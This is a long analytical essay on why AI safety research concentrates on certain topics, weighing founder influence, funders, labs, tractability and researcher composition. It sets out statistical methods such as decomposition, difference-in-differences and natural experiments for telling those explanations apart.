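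Conference papers may also be poor evidence on this question, since they omit much of what the safety community writes. Agent foundations still has a place in that community. MATS recruits fellows who can do hard formal work in the field, and warns that theoretical results usually take longer than experiments. This continued interest could reflect deference to Yudkowsky, or a reasonable bet on slow research that universities and companies neglect.

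The field's current leaders don't simply repeat its founders' priorities. In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees which dangers deserved more resources. Of the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. Opinion leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, the founders' central concern. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and given them memos by prominent figures that promoted work on human power grabs. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. If the critic is right, the community now defers to newer thinkers instead of the founders.

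### Founders who judge grants

Some early thinkers now help decide who gets money. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform launched in July 2026, pools money from several donors and asks part-time evaluators to recommend grants. Manifund lists fifteen evaluators, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The list also includes Benson-Tilsen and Ngo, who have thought hard about the dangers of deferring to Yudkowsky.

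The platform expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, roughly 2% of what Manifund's listed funders expect to give in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares are two of its fifteen evaluators. The platform had published no list of grants by November, so outsiders could not yet check whether the money favoured the topics the two prefer. If it published each evaluator's ratings, readers could compare what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to fund with what the other thirteen wanted.

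A smaller programme is more clearly tied to an early agenda. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, a problem that Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues set out in a 2015 paper. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and the fund has paid another $75,000 in prizes for existing work. If some applicants took up corrigibility because of the fund, money was the immediate cause of their choice, but the fund would not exist without the early thinkers' idea.

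## The case that topics follow what is feasible

Even without influential early thinkers, a field would study some topics more than others, because some experiments take an afternoon and others take years. If researchers choose topics where they can easily make progress and publish, AI safety's skews may need little social explanation. Choosing feasible projects is also good practice. *Spiers Memorial Lecture* (2024), a guide to AI research in chemistry, advises scientists to consider novelty, importance and feasibility, in that order, before starting a project.

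### Why cheap and measurable work spreads

Much interpretability research needs only an open model, one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) used the weights of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and prompts generated from templates. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study on GPT-2 and two larger open models, using a shared software library for examining models' internals. Neither project needed human participants or a frontier lab's permission.

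CSET compared more than 250 publications that relied on access to open models' weights with more than 130 that used closed models. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Examining a model's internals or retraining it usually required the weights. The three largest safety topics fit this pattern, since outsiders can study interpretability and alignment training on open models and can red-team a closed model by prompting it.

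Automatic scoring speeds up such work further because a program can test thousands of attacks overnight. Only about 1% of safety papers study people, whereas Silva and Oduro found such studies in 10.5% of ethics papers. Safety researchers may have inherited this habit from machine learning. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) complained that running an algorithm on downloaded data is easy, while finding a real problem, collecting the right data and persuading anyone to use the solution are hard. It added that reviewers often took a narrow view of what counted as a contribution to the field.

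The evidence that reviewers treat topics differently is stronger than the evidence that they prefer measurable results. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 50,289 papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2021 to 2026. Papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among 2026 papers that scored about 5, acceptance rates typically differed by 6 percentage points between two topics. Ten fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 32.5% that year, against about 25% for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. A student who noticed this would have a reason to choose a fast-growing topic. But growing topics may also attract better papers, and the study didn't compare papers with measurable results to other papers.

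*Comparative advantage* could divide people between technical and policy work even if conferences treated all topics alike. Suppose a computer scientist can write three interpretability papers or two governance papers a year, while a lawyer can write half an interpretability paper or one governance paper. For each governance paper she writes, the computer scientist gives up one and a half interpretability papers, while the lawyer gives up only half of one. Together they produce more if the computer scientist sticks to interpretability, even though she also writes governance papers faster than the lawyer. A field that recruits mostly computer scientists will therefore produce mostly technical research, even if nobody in it thinks governance is unimportant.

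Easy topics can also come to dominate a field without anyone preferring them. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on an easier one, gets results and keeps his funding. Suppose that newcomers split evenly between a hard topic and an easy one, and that each year 20% of those on the hard topic and 80% of those on the easy one get a result. If everyone without a result leaves, the easy topic has 80% of the remaining researchers after one year and 94% after two.

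Wentworth compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. One reviewer of his post replied that much of what it criticises is "correct prioritization by tractability". They disagree about whether results on the easier problems reduce the danger. A topic can be easy to study and publish on without reducing the danger, and the process Wentworth describes, which selects who stays in the field, rewards work on such topics as much as work that does reduce it. He accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones, but he offers no data on who stays or why.

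### What it costs to study people

The best evidence on cost comes from Bo and colleagues, who published their study of research with human participants in August 2026. Their survey covered 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI's social effects, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy and related subjects. They also interviewed 17 experts drawn from the same four groups. Respondents rated how much various obstacles had hindered their own research with people, on a scale that runs from 0 to 4 in the published results:

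| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Worries about publication | 1.0 |
| Ethics approval | 1.0 |
| Worries about career | 0.9 |

Practical obstacles mattered most, as the feasibility account predicts. But respondents rated publication low, which weakens the case for blaming conference reviewers. Respondents in every discipline also thought studies of people would be more useful in their work than their current practice suggests, so lack of interest is a poor explanation for the shortage of them.

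One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at "less than a thousand dollars". Another had planned a $300,000 or so study of people using AI, drawing on neuroscience, but had to abandon it after losing a grant. A third said that field studies depend on partnerships and might take ten times as long for a smaller result. According to a colleague, even a researcher who already ran large human studies wanted to go back to building benchmarks, because a few months' work would reliably produce a paper.

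The 300-fold difference in cost is an extreme comparison. Each figure comes from one person, and a study that uses neuroscience costs more than a set of interviews. The lower figure probably leaves out salaries. If each project also took $50,000 of researchers' time, the ratio would fall to about seven, which would still matter to a doctoral student with no grant.

Cost can't be the whole explanation. Ethics researchers pay participants at the same rates, yet they study people about ten times as often as safety researchers do. Some of that difference comes from the questions each field asks, since tracing a computation inside GPT-2 doesn't require participants. But safety researchers do need participants to study whether chatbots manipulate their users and whether people can supervise AI systems.

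Training seems to account for some of the rest. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods 1.9 on average, compared with 0.9 for those who study social effects, and were more inclined to use existing data. Several interviewees had supervisors or institutions that opposed human studies or saw little value in them. One woman in a highly theoretical group avoided them because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as women's research. Gender discouraged her from choosing the less usual method, so a simple comparison of what men and women publish would miss its effect.

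Bo and colleagues recruited the interviewees from survey respondents who had volunteered for a follow-up, and most already had some experience studying people. The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but they can't show how common each one is. They also provide little evidence about researchers who have never considered studying people.

### Do newcomers converge?

If cost and publishability determine topics, people with similar technical skills should choose the same ones, regardless of their social background or who pays them. Topics should also change when new tools or models arrive. Comparative advantage complicates this, because it predicts that people with different training will choose different topics.

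The early history of interpretability supports convergence. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, language researchers were publishing on the internals of neural networks by 2016. They held a dedicated workshop in 2018, and their main conference gave the subject its own track in 2020. The safety researchers who made "mechanistic interpretability" popular began with image models and turned to language models in 2021, without engaging much with the earlier group. Even so, the two communities studied many of the same things, such as individual neurons and the information that can be read from a model's internal states. The newcomers often rediscovered old results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise describe separate language and vision communities that came together under one name. (Saphra is an author of both histories, so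 they are not independent.)

The later spread of the name fits the feasibility account less well. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that money and social connections around the safety community gave language researchers an incentive to call their work "mechanistic". Counts based on the phrase may therefore include some relabelled work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 papers with the phrase in a large citation database for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, and links the growth since 2020 to the term's introduction. It also says that few people work on the subject because it demands so much expertise and effort.

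Classifying papers by meaning avoids most of this problem. Silva and Oduro's figures imply that the number of papers on interpretability and monitoring rose from about 19 in 2020 to about 420 in 2025, even though these topics' share of safety research fell as researchers turned their attention to chat models. Topics changed when the models changed, as the feasibility account predicts.

But language models changed what seemed important as well as what was possible. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and attributes the growth to demand from hospitals, lawyers and security agencies, which need to know why the large models they adopt produce particular answers. A funder or a lab could have noticed the same need, so the timing of the growth alone doesn't favour feasibility over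 the other explanations.

A better test is whether researchers outside the safety organisations took up interpretability as readily as those inside. If they did, direct grants and jobs at safety organisations would be less likely causes of the skew. The public dataset of papers from three machine-learning conferences records each paper's topic and any known link to a safety organisation or funder, but its published totals don't combine the two. Interpretability's share of the papers without a link could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 39%. Anyone could narrow that range by sorting the papers by both topic and link. Even a high share wouldn't show whether the outsiders had found the topic themselves or copied it from the safety organisations.

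Interpretability researchers in different disciplines use different methods. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) found that mechanistic interpretability made up a large share of interpretability papers in language technology but was rare in other fields, where researchers more often used clustering or built simple models that imitate complicated ones. Comparative advantage would predict this, but the other fields also work with different data and models, which could explain the difference too.

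Some topics are also scarcer than their feasibility would suggest. Specialists consider evaluations of dangerous capabilities highly tractable, yet conferences publish few papers on them. MATS cut interpretability's share of places in winter 2024–25, though the field had not become harder. Prospective mentors had asked for 223 fellows, about three times as many as the programme could take. By choosing among those requests, MATS decided which projects were feasible for that group of newcomers.

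### Who decides what is feasible

Two recent scoring guides for research ideas show how much judgements of feasibility depend on what the assessor assumes. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) gives 2 out of 5 for data when a project needs large-scale collection, expert annotation or permission for access, and 5 when good data are already public. *TIGER* (2026) tells assessors not to mark an idea down merely because it is expensive or crosses disciplines. A proposal to follow lonely people for a year to see whether a chatbot makes them more dependent on it would score badly on *AlphaIdeaBench*'s data scale but could do well under *TIGER*. Both rules are reasonable, because *AlphaIdeaBench* judges ideas against a fixed budget, whereas *TIGER* is more concerned with whether the evidence could settle the question.

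Other obstacles have different causes, and institutions could remove many of them:

| Obstacle | Main source | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| No existing system shows the behaviour | The problem | More capable models |
| The harm takes years to appear | The problem | Little, except better early signs |
| Nobody knows how to measure the harm | Mostly the problem | New methods |
| Participants cost too much | Budgets | Larger grants |
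| Researchers can't examine a model | Lab policy | Released weights or supervised access |
| The employer has no ethics board | Institutions | A university partner |
| Supervisors or reviewers dislike the method | Institutions | Other supervisors and review criteria |
| Researchers don't know the method | Training | Courses, or recruits from other disciplines |

The feasibility account competes with the others only in the first three rows. In the rest, feasibility is partly a means by which funders, labs and the people already in the field influence topics. For example, Bo and colleagues note that several large grant programmes have asked mainly for technical work, and argue that such wording discourages researchers from proposing human studies. A researcher who then chooses a benchmark because it is more feasible is still influenced by the funder, who helped make it so.

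Even obstacles inherent in a research problem can change quickly. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) points out that AI agents are improving so fast that an intractable problem may become tractable within a few months, although checking and publishing the results can still take considerable work. Agents will probably widen the gap between computational research and research on people, since they can write and run an experiment overnight but can't shorten a year-long study of chatbot users.

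Training can also affect how hard a problem looks. Wentworth says that physicists often see a way into alignment problems where typical science and engineering undergraduates see none. He blames the field's preference for easy problems largely on recruitment through effective altruism's student groups. The reviewer who defended tractability objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Neither compares what physicists and other recruits achieve on the same problem.

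## What statistical comparisons can and cannot separate

Much of the evidence for each of the five explanations also fits at least one of the others. They differ more sharply about what should happen when something changes. If only one explanation were true, these would be the likely effects on research topics:

| Change | Composition | Funder strategy | Lab dependence | Founder effect | Tractability |
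|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher moves from a university to a lab | Keeps the same topic | Keeps it unless the funding changes too | Takes up the lab's topics | Keeps the same topic | Switches only if the move makes other work easier |
| A large funder leaves | None | The funder's favoured topics shrink | Little, unless more people turn to the labs | None | The costliest topics shrink |
| People from a different background enter | They choose different topics | They study what grants pay for | They study what labs want | They take up the old agenda if they learn it from the same texts and people | They choose the same topics as others with their skills |
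| An influential founder leaves the field | None | None | None | The founder's topics lose ground, or rival topics gain | None |
| An expensive tool becomes free | None | Little | Outsiders study topics the labs had neglected | Little | Work that needs the tool grows quickly |

Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart. If evaluations shrink after a funder leaves, the funder may have favoured them, or evaluations may cost more than other work. A lack of change after a founder leaves would not refute the founder account, because the founder's books and students may still have influence.

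Most data on AI safety researchers show who studied what at a single point in time and record no such event. Analysts therefore have to compare people who differ in one respect and hope they are alike in the others.

### A model of topic choice

Take governance as the topic, and let *p* be the probability that a particular researcher studies it. A simple model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *cC* + *dD* + *fF* + *eE* + *mM*.

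The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Each capital letter stands for a fact about the researcher and equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. The small letter in front of it is a coefficient, which measures how much that fact changes the odds among people who are alike in the other four respects:

- **Composition (*C*):** the researcher is a woman. If *c* is positive, women are more likely to study governance than men with the same training, funder, employer and mentor.
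- **Discipline (*D*):** the researcher trained in law or social science. The coefficient *d* compares such people with those who have technical degrees.
- **Funder (*F*):** the researcher's main funder asks for work on governance, and *f* measures the difference this makes.
- **Employer (*E*):** the researcher works at a frontier lab. A negative *e* means that lab staff study governance less than similar people elsewhere.
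- **Mentor (*M*):** the researcher's mentor studies governance, and *m* measures how far people follow their mentors.

A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of studying governance, which would raise a 10% chance to 18%, or a 50% chance to 67%.

The remaining term, *a*, sets the odds for a researcher when none of the five facts applies. It includes whatever affects all researchers alike, such as how tractable governance is and how much the field's founders wrote about it. Comparing researchers at a single time therefore can't separate tractability from founder influence that reaches everyone. An analyst would need to track how *a* changes over time, or find researchers who had never encountered the founders' ideas.

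Even the other coefficients are hard to estimate if the facts are correlated. Suppose everyone with a governance mentor also had a grant for governance research, and nobody else had such a grant. We could not then separate the mentor's effect from the funder's, however much data we had. The overlap in AI safety is less extreme, but it is probably large because funders pay for fellowships that assign mentors.

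### Dividing a gap between groups

If women study governance more often than men, an analyst may want to know how much of the gap comes from where they work. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a gap into two parts. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version based on regression in 1973, and many researchers now call the method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, object that the joint name can mislead, because the two methods give the same result only under certain conditions. They give the same result here because the outcome is a yes or no, the explanatory factors are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one.

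For each type of employer, let *s* be the share of a group that works there and *r* the share of those people who study governance, with *W* for women and *M* for men. Adding up over employers,

explained part = Σ (*s*W − *s*M) × (*r*W + *r*M) / 2

unexplained part = Σ (*r*W − *r*M) × (*s*W + *s*M) / 2.

The gap between women and men in choice of topic is the sum of two parts. The explained part comes from women and men working for different types of employer. The unexplained part comes from women and men with the same type of employer choosing different topics.

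Here is an invented field of 1,000 researchers:

| Employer | Women | Men | Share of women who study governance | Share of men who study governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 50 | 450 | 5% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 150 | 350 | 25% | 25% |

In this field, 20% of the women and 13.75% of the men study governance, a gap of 6.25 percentage points. Labs employ 25% of the women and 56.25% of the men. Since 5% of lab researchers study governance, labs contribute (25% − 56.25%) × 5%, or −1.56 points, to the explained part of the gap. Other employers, where 25% of researchers study governance, contribute (75% − 43.75%) × 25%, or 7.81 points. The explained part is therefore the full 6.25 points. A survey of only gender and topic would seem to show that women prefer governance, even though women and men with the same type of employer study it equally often.

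Recruiting more women might not increase governance research here. Suppose women became half of the field, but labs kept 500 posts in total, other employers kept another 500, and neither group changed its mix of topics. Governance would still account for 5% of the lab posts and 25% of the others, which is 150 people, or 15% of the field, as before. If the number of posts instead adjusted so that three-quarters of the women still worked outside labs, governance would rise to 16.9%. The decomposition can't show which would happen, because it contains no information about how employers create posts.

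*Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) applied the same kind of arithmetic to papers submitted to ICLR. The conference accepted 27.6% of papers whose first author was a man and 22.1% of those whose first author was a woman. If women had kept their own topics but had men's acceptance rate within each topic, their rate would have been 27.8%, so their choice of topics explained none of the gap. The study measured how topics affect acceptance, not why people choose them, but it shows that simple arithmetic can rule out a plausible explanation.

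The formula averages women's and men's rates, but one could also use either group's rates alone. In the invented field this makes no difference, because the rates are the same. Now suppose that 30% of the women at labs and 20% of the women elsewhere study governance, while the men's rates stay the same. The gap is now 8.75 points. If we use men's rates, women's scarcity at labs raises their share in governance by 6.25 points, but if we use women's rates, it lowers that share by 3.1 points. The average is a rise of 1.6 points, which hides the disagreement over whether the effect is positive or negative.

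*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) found such reversals in real data on men and women in intensive care. For patients with moderately raised heart rates, one calculation suggested that men's condition on admission raised their death rate by 2.1 percentage points, while the other suggested that it lowered the rate by 0.7 points, a figure indistinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, at least one part of the gap changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with the most complex model. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level, so most could have been noise. Quintero and colleagues advise reporting both calculations, which would be sensible for topics too.

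### When employer is part of the explanation

The table in the original example could also arise if gender did affect who works on governance. Suppose the women were more interested in governance than the men, and many turned down lab jobs because labs offered so little of it. Suppose also that outside the labs, there were fewer governance posts than people who wanted them, and employers filled them without regard to gender, so a quarter of the women and a quarter of the men there got one. The numbers would be the same, but women's interests would have caused the whole gap, and holding employer fixed would have hidden that effect completely.

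In this version, employer is a mediator, and *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) lists holding a mediator fixed among the adjustments that make an estimate worse. As *Gender Differences in Wage Expectations* (2020) argues, even the "explained" part of a pay gap may come from gender's effect on choices of degree and career.

Holding employer fixed can also create a difference that didn't exist. Suppose labs hire people who are either well connected or very keen on alignment training, and men tend to have better connections. The women hired will then be keener on alignment training, on average, than the men hired, even if women and men in the whole field are equally keen. *When less conditioning provides better estimates*, a paper on social mobility research, describes the same problem in studies of how a mother's education affects her child's. Holding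 the father's education fixed can create a false link between the mother's education and the father's other traits.

The topics researchers study may also influence where they work. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, 2021) found that people who worked on deep learning were more likely than other AI researchers to move to industry.

Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, argue that the usual decomposition answers no causal question by design. They propose one that does, and that divides a gap into four parts. If the suspected cause is a lab job, the parts are:

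- **Baseline:** the gap that would exist if nobody worked at a lab.
- **Prevalence:** the part that arises because men take lab jobs more often than women do.
- **Effect:** the part that arises because a lab job changes one group's topics more, on average, than the other's.
- **Selection:** the part that arises because members of one group are better at avoiding labs when a lab job would change their topic.

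Earlier methods had no equivalent of the selection part, which could matter here. Suppose there are 100 women and 100 men, and half of each group works at labs. In each group, 20 people would study governance outside a lab but could not do so inside one. The men end up at labs regardless of their interests, so 10 of those 20 men work there and give up governance. All 20 of the women insist on governance and stay out of labs. Twice as many women as men then study governance, although the two groups had the same interests, the same rate of lab employment and the same average reduction in governance work from a lab job. The usual decomposition would classify the whole gap as unexplained, and a reader might wrongly attribute it to a difference in interests.

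Yu and Elwert's estimates rely on the assumption that, among people of the same gender with the same recorded characteristics, nothing unrecorded influences both whether they join a lab and what they study. This assumption is demanding, because an existing interest in a topic influences both. The method is therefore of little use for explaining skews in AI safety research unless somebody recorded people's interests before they took their jobs.

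Asking about jobs instead of gender avoids some of these difficulties. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) interprets a decomposition as an estimate of how a gap would change if two groups had the same distribution of some characteristic, such as employer. Under both explanations of the original table, the gap would vanish if women and men had the same distribution of employers. The explanations differ on why women rarely work at labs now and whether more of them would apply if labs opened more governance posts. A lab that wanted to hire more women would need to know which explanation was true.

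### The people who left

Surveys and paper counts mostly miss people who tried AI safety research and gave up. If leaving depends on both a person's gender and their topic, data on the people who remain can be misleading.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men join the field, and half of each group starts in governance and half in interpretability. After three years, 80% of the men remain in each topic. Of the women, 80% remain in governance but only 40% in interpretability, perhaps because the interpretability teams treated them badly. The remaining men are still evenly divided, but 40 of the 60 remaining women, or 67%, study governance. An analyst who saw only these people would find a 17-point gap and might attribute it to taste, though the women and men had wanted the same things when they arrived. (If women had left both topics at the same rate, the gap would not have appeared.)

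Departures can also conceal a real difference, for instance if the women who care most about discrimination leave for AI ethics.

*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) explains that this kind of selection can distort associations in health research, both when people enter a study and when they drop out. The example shows why it is unsafe to assume, as researchers often do, that an unrepresentative sample will give the wrong averages but the right associations between variables.

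Economists encountered this problem when studying pay. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that people take a job only if the wage exceeds the lowest they would accept, so data on employees omit those who turned down poor offers. One remedy is to study a group in which nearly everyone has a job. Former MATS fellows are fairly close to such a group, since most of them went on to work on AI safety. But mentors had already selected the fellows, and that selection would still affect the comparison. It would be better to survey all the applicants about their work over time, including those who left.

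### How many people a study needs

Small numbers limit all these methods. If a share *p* of *n* people in a random sample study a topic, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers included about 12 women. If 20% of women study governance, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points in either direction, so the survey could hardly distinguish a topic that few women choose from one that 40% choose. One woman's answer changes the percentage by about eight points. The margin of error is a rough approximation with so few people, but a more exact method would not make the sample informative.

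Other surveys do better, as the margins for the same 20% share show:

| Sample | Women | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers (Berg and colleagues) | about 12 | 23 |
| AI researchers in general (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) | 52 | 11 |
| Experts on AI risk (Saeri and colleagues) | 71 | 9 |
| Applicants to MATS, summer 2026 | 430 | 4 |

A gap between two groups is harder to measure than a single share. With 200 women and 800 men, as in the invented field, a study would detect a true gap of 6.25 points only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 380 women and 1,520 men, which is more people than the rough 2025 estimate of 1,100 full-time workers in all of AI safety. A complete census would describe the current field exactly, but an analyst still couldn't rule out that a gap of this size arose by chance.

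Those figures are for one comparison. Dividing people by employer, training and funder as well leaves far fewer in each group. Testing many topics can also produce false differences. An analyst who compared men and women on all 17 topics in the paper counts, with the usual 5% threshold, should expect about one even if the two groups had identical interests.

The newer MATS applicants are the most promising group to compare, judging by sample size alone. With 430 women and 918 men, a comparison would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 6.25 percentage points in what they want to study. If MATS published this group's stated interests by both gender and training, researchers could properly test the gender differences it reported among earlier applicants. The test would measure preferences at entry, before most employers and mentors have influenced them.

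### The data a good study would need

A convincing study would follow several thousand people from their first application to a safety programme or job, including those who were rejected or who left, and record the following about each of them:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Gender, race, class and country of origin, as people report them | Guesses from names are unreliable |
| Degrees and earlier jobs | To separate training from composition |
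| Topics they wanted to study before applying | To separate existing interests from the effect of a job |
| Every employer, with dates and the offers they declined | To see what choices they had |
| Grants they sought, whether or not they won them | To see whether money changed their plans |
| Mentors, and what those mentors studied | To separate mentors from funders and employers |
| How they divided their time among topics each year | To include unpublished work |
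| When and why they left | To avoid studying only those who stayed |

Statistical comparisons need to record country of origin separately from current location because researchers move. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 49% of the AI researchers came from Asia but only 18% lived there. A study that used employers' addresses would count many of those from Asia as North American or European.

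Parts of this dataset already exist. Silva and Oduro have topic labels for 2,182 safety papers, and Roytburg and Miller have a list of 20,690 safety and ethics authors. Matching the two would show which authors write on which topics, and public profiles could show where many of them work. But the combined data would not cover rejected applicants, unpublished work or what people originally hoped to study.

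Some analyses are possible without compromising privacy. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method requires only the proportions in each category, not individual records. A fellowship could publish a table of applicants by gender, training and preferred topic without releasing anyone's form. It would have to merge small categories, because readers could otherwise identify, for example, the only woman working on control at a particular lab.

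Nobody appears to have assembled such records for AI safety. The nearest study in AI is Tint's comparison of topics in language technology. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* found far more women among leading authors on fairness than on other topics, but it did not control for employer, funder or training. Tint cites other research that found that leading women in the field were more common at large technology companies than at universities, the opposite of the pattern in the invented example. Comparing people with the same type of employer could therefore make the gap in fairness research larger or smaller, depending on how much of that research companies do.

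Studies of science as a whole have combined identity and institution on a much larger scale. *Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022) examined how topics vary with authors' race and gender. According to Georgia Tech's *Study Examines Diversity in Research Publishing* (2022), it covered more than 5 million articles from 2008 to 2019 and found Black, Latina and White women underrepresented in physics, mathematics and engineering and heavily overrepresented in health. *The Howard-Harvard effect* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics typical of each group with those typical of different kinds of American university.

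*The Howard-Harvard effect* concludes that who a university's authors are doesn't fully explain its mix of topics. It also finds that groups within prestigious universities differ, with White men and Black women at opposite ends of the scale. This suggests that both the institution and the researcher's identity matter. But the study compares groups and doesn't follow people who move between universities, so it can't show whether universities changed what people studied or attracted people who already studied it.

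The closest match to the dataset described here is in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019). It covers 157,549 NIH grant applications from 2011 to 2015, including unsuccessful ones, and applicants' self-reported race. The researchers used software to sort the applications into 150 topics. Specialists who were given small sets of applications to sort reproduced the software's groups 97.6% of the time.

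Eight of the 150 topics accounted for 37.5% of Black scientists' applications, many of them about health disparities and work with patients. Six of those eight topics had award rates significantly below average. Half of Black scientists' applications involved human participants, compared with 32% of White scientists'. Hoppe and colleagues controlled for applicants' career stage, past grants, publications and type of institution. Among applications that reached a full discussion by reviewers, adding topic to the model narrowed the racial gap in awards by 21%.

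Even this study uses topic to explain who gets money and doesn't explain why people chose their topics. To find that out, an analyst would have to use the same records with topic as the outcome, and add what the applicants had wanted to study earlier. Hoppe and colleagues also don't list the budget of the NIH institute that would have paid for each project among their controls. Some topics may have had low award rates because the institute responsible for them had less money per application, in which case reviewers' tastes would matter less than the study implies.

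The NIH could do this work because it held both the applications and the applicants' personal details, including race, which it does not make public. In AI safety, the large funders and fellowships are in that position, but such a study would have to measure their own influence on research topics. They could let outside researchers analyse the records under a confidentiality agreement, with the comparisons chosen in advance.

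## Natural experiments from new groups of researchers

Even complete records would mostly describe people who chose their own employers and topics. We can learn more from the sudden arrival of an *entrant group*, a set of researchers who join a field together and differ from those already in it. If the group joined for reasons unrelated to the field's topics, a change in those topics soon afterwards is evidence of the newcomers' influence.

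### Comparing two changes

Comparing a field before and after a new group arrives can't isolate the group's effect, because topics also change for other reasons. *Difference-in-differences* addresses this by subtracting the change in a comparison group, as when comparing people who joined labs with people who moved between universities. Suppose two research institutes employ only engineers, and then lawyers join the first. Governance grows from 10% to 25% of the work at the first institute and from 12% to 20% at the second, so the estimated effect of the lawyers is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points.

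The method assumes that governance would have grown by the same number of points at both institutes if the lawyers had never come, though the institutes can start at different levels. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Analysts can check whether governance grew by similar amounts at both institutes in earlier years, but that can't rule out another change at only the first institute, such as a grant for governance research that paid for the lawyers.

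The estimate is also biased if the newcomers influence the comparison group. If engineers at the second institute read the lawyers' papers and take up governance too, the subtraction removes part of the lawyers' effect. AI safety is probably more prone to this problem than most fields, because it is small and many of its researchers read the same forums.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

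The collapse of the Soviet Union comes close to an ideal natural experiment. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran identified 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated afterwards. Of these, 336 settled in the United States, where 29,392 mathematicians were already active.

Hardly anyone in either country had expected the collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet rivals or colleagues in mind. The two countries also specialised in very different fields, because the Soviet authorities had restricted contact with the West for decades. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 on statistics. Borjas and Doran trace such differences largely to a few influential people, such as Andrey Kolmogorov, who built a school of probability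 in Moscow. Many émigrés therefore entered some American fields and very few entered others, for reasons that had little to do with what Americans wanted.

American employers influenced which émigrés came, so Borjas and Doran measured each American's exposure by the fields of all Soviet mathematicians before the collapse, rather than the fields of those who arrived.

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, then looked at topics. They called the ten most common fields in the Soviet Union "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style", and sorted Americans who were active before 1992 by the field of their first paper. The table shows how likely their later papers were to fall in the other group of fields:

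| Field of first paper | 1980s | By 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet-style | 30–35% | about 50% |
| American-style | about 20% | about 20% or slightly less |

After allowing for each person's habits and experience, they estimated that the arrival made Americans who had started in Soviet-style fields about 12 percentage points more likely to publish elsewhere, relative to other Americans. New American mathematicians seemed to avoid these fields too. The share whose first paper was in one of them fell from 32.0% before 1992 to 25.1% afterwards, but this simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other fields were growing anyway.

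The émigrés mostly kept their research interests. Soviet-style fields accounted for 47% of their papers before 1992 and 41% of those they published in the United States in the 1990s. That fits the view that different people study different things, but the émigrés differed in training as well as nationality.

Even so, the émigrés' papers hardly changed the overall mix. They averaged about 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, or about 9,100 in all, while American mathematicians published about 381,000 over almost the same period. If 41% of the émigrés' papers were in Soviet-style fields, adding them would raise those fields' share from 29.8% to only 30.1%, still below the 33.4% among American mathematicians before 1992. The émigrés can't be responsible for all of that fall, but it shows how a group can bring its own topics into a field even as those topics' share of papers falls.

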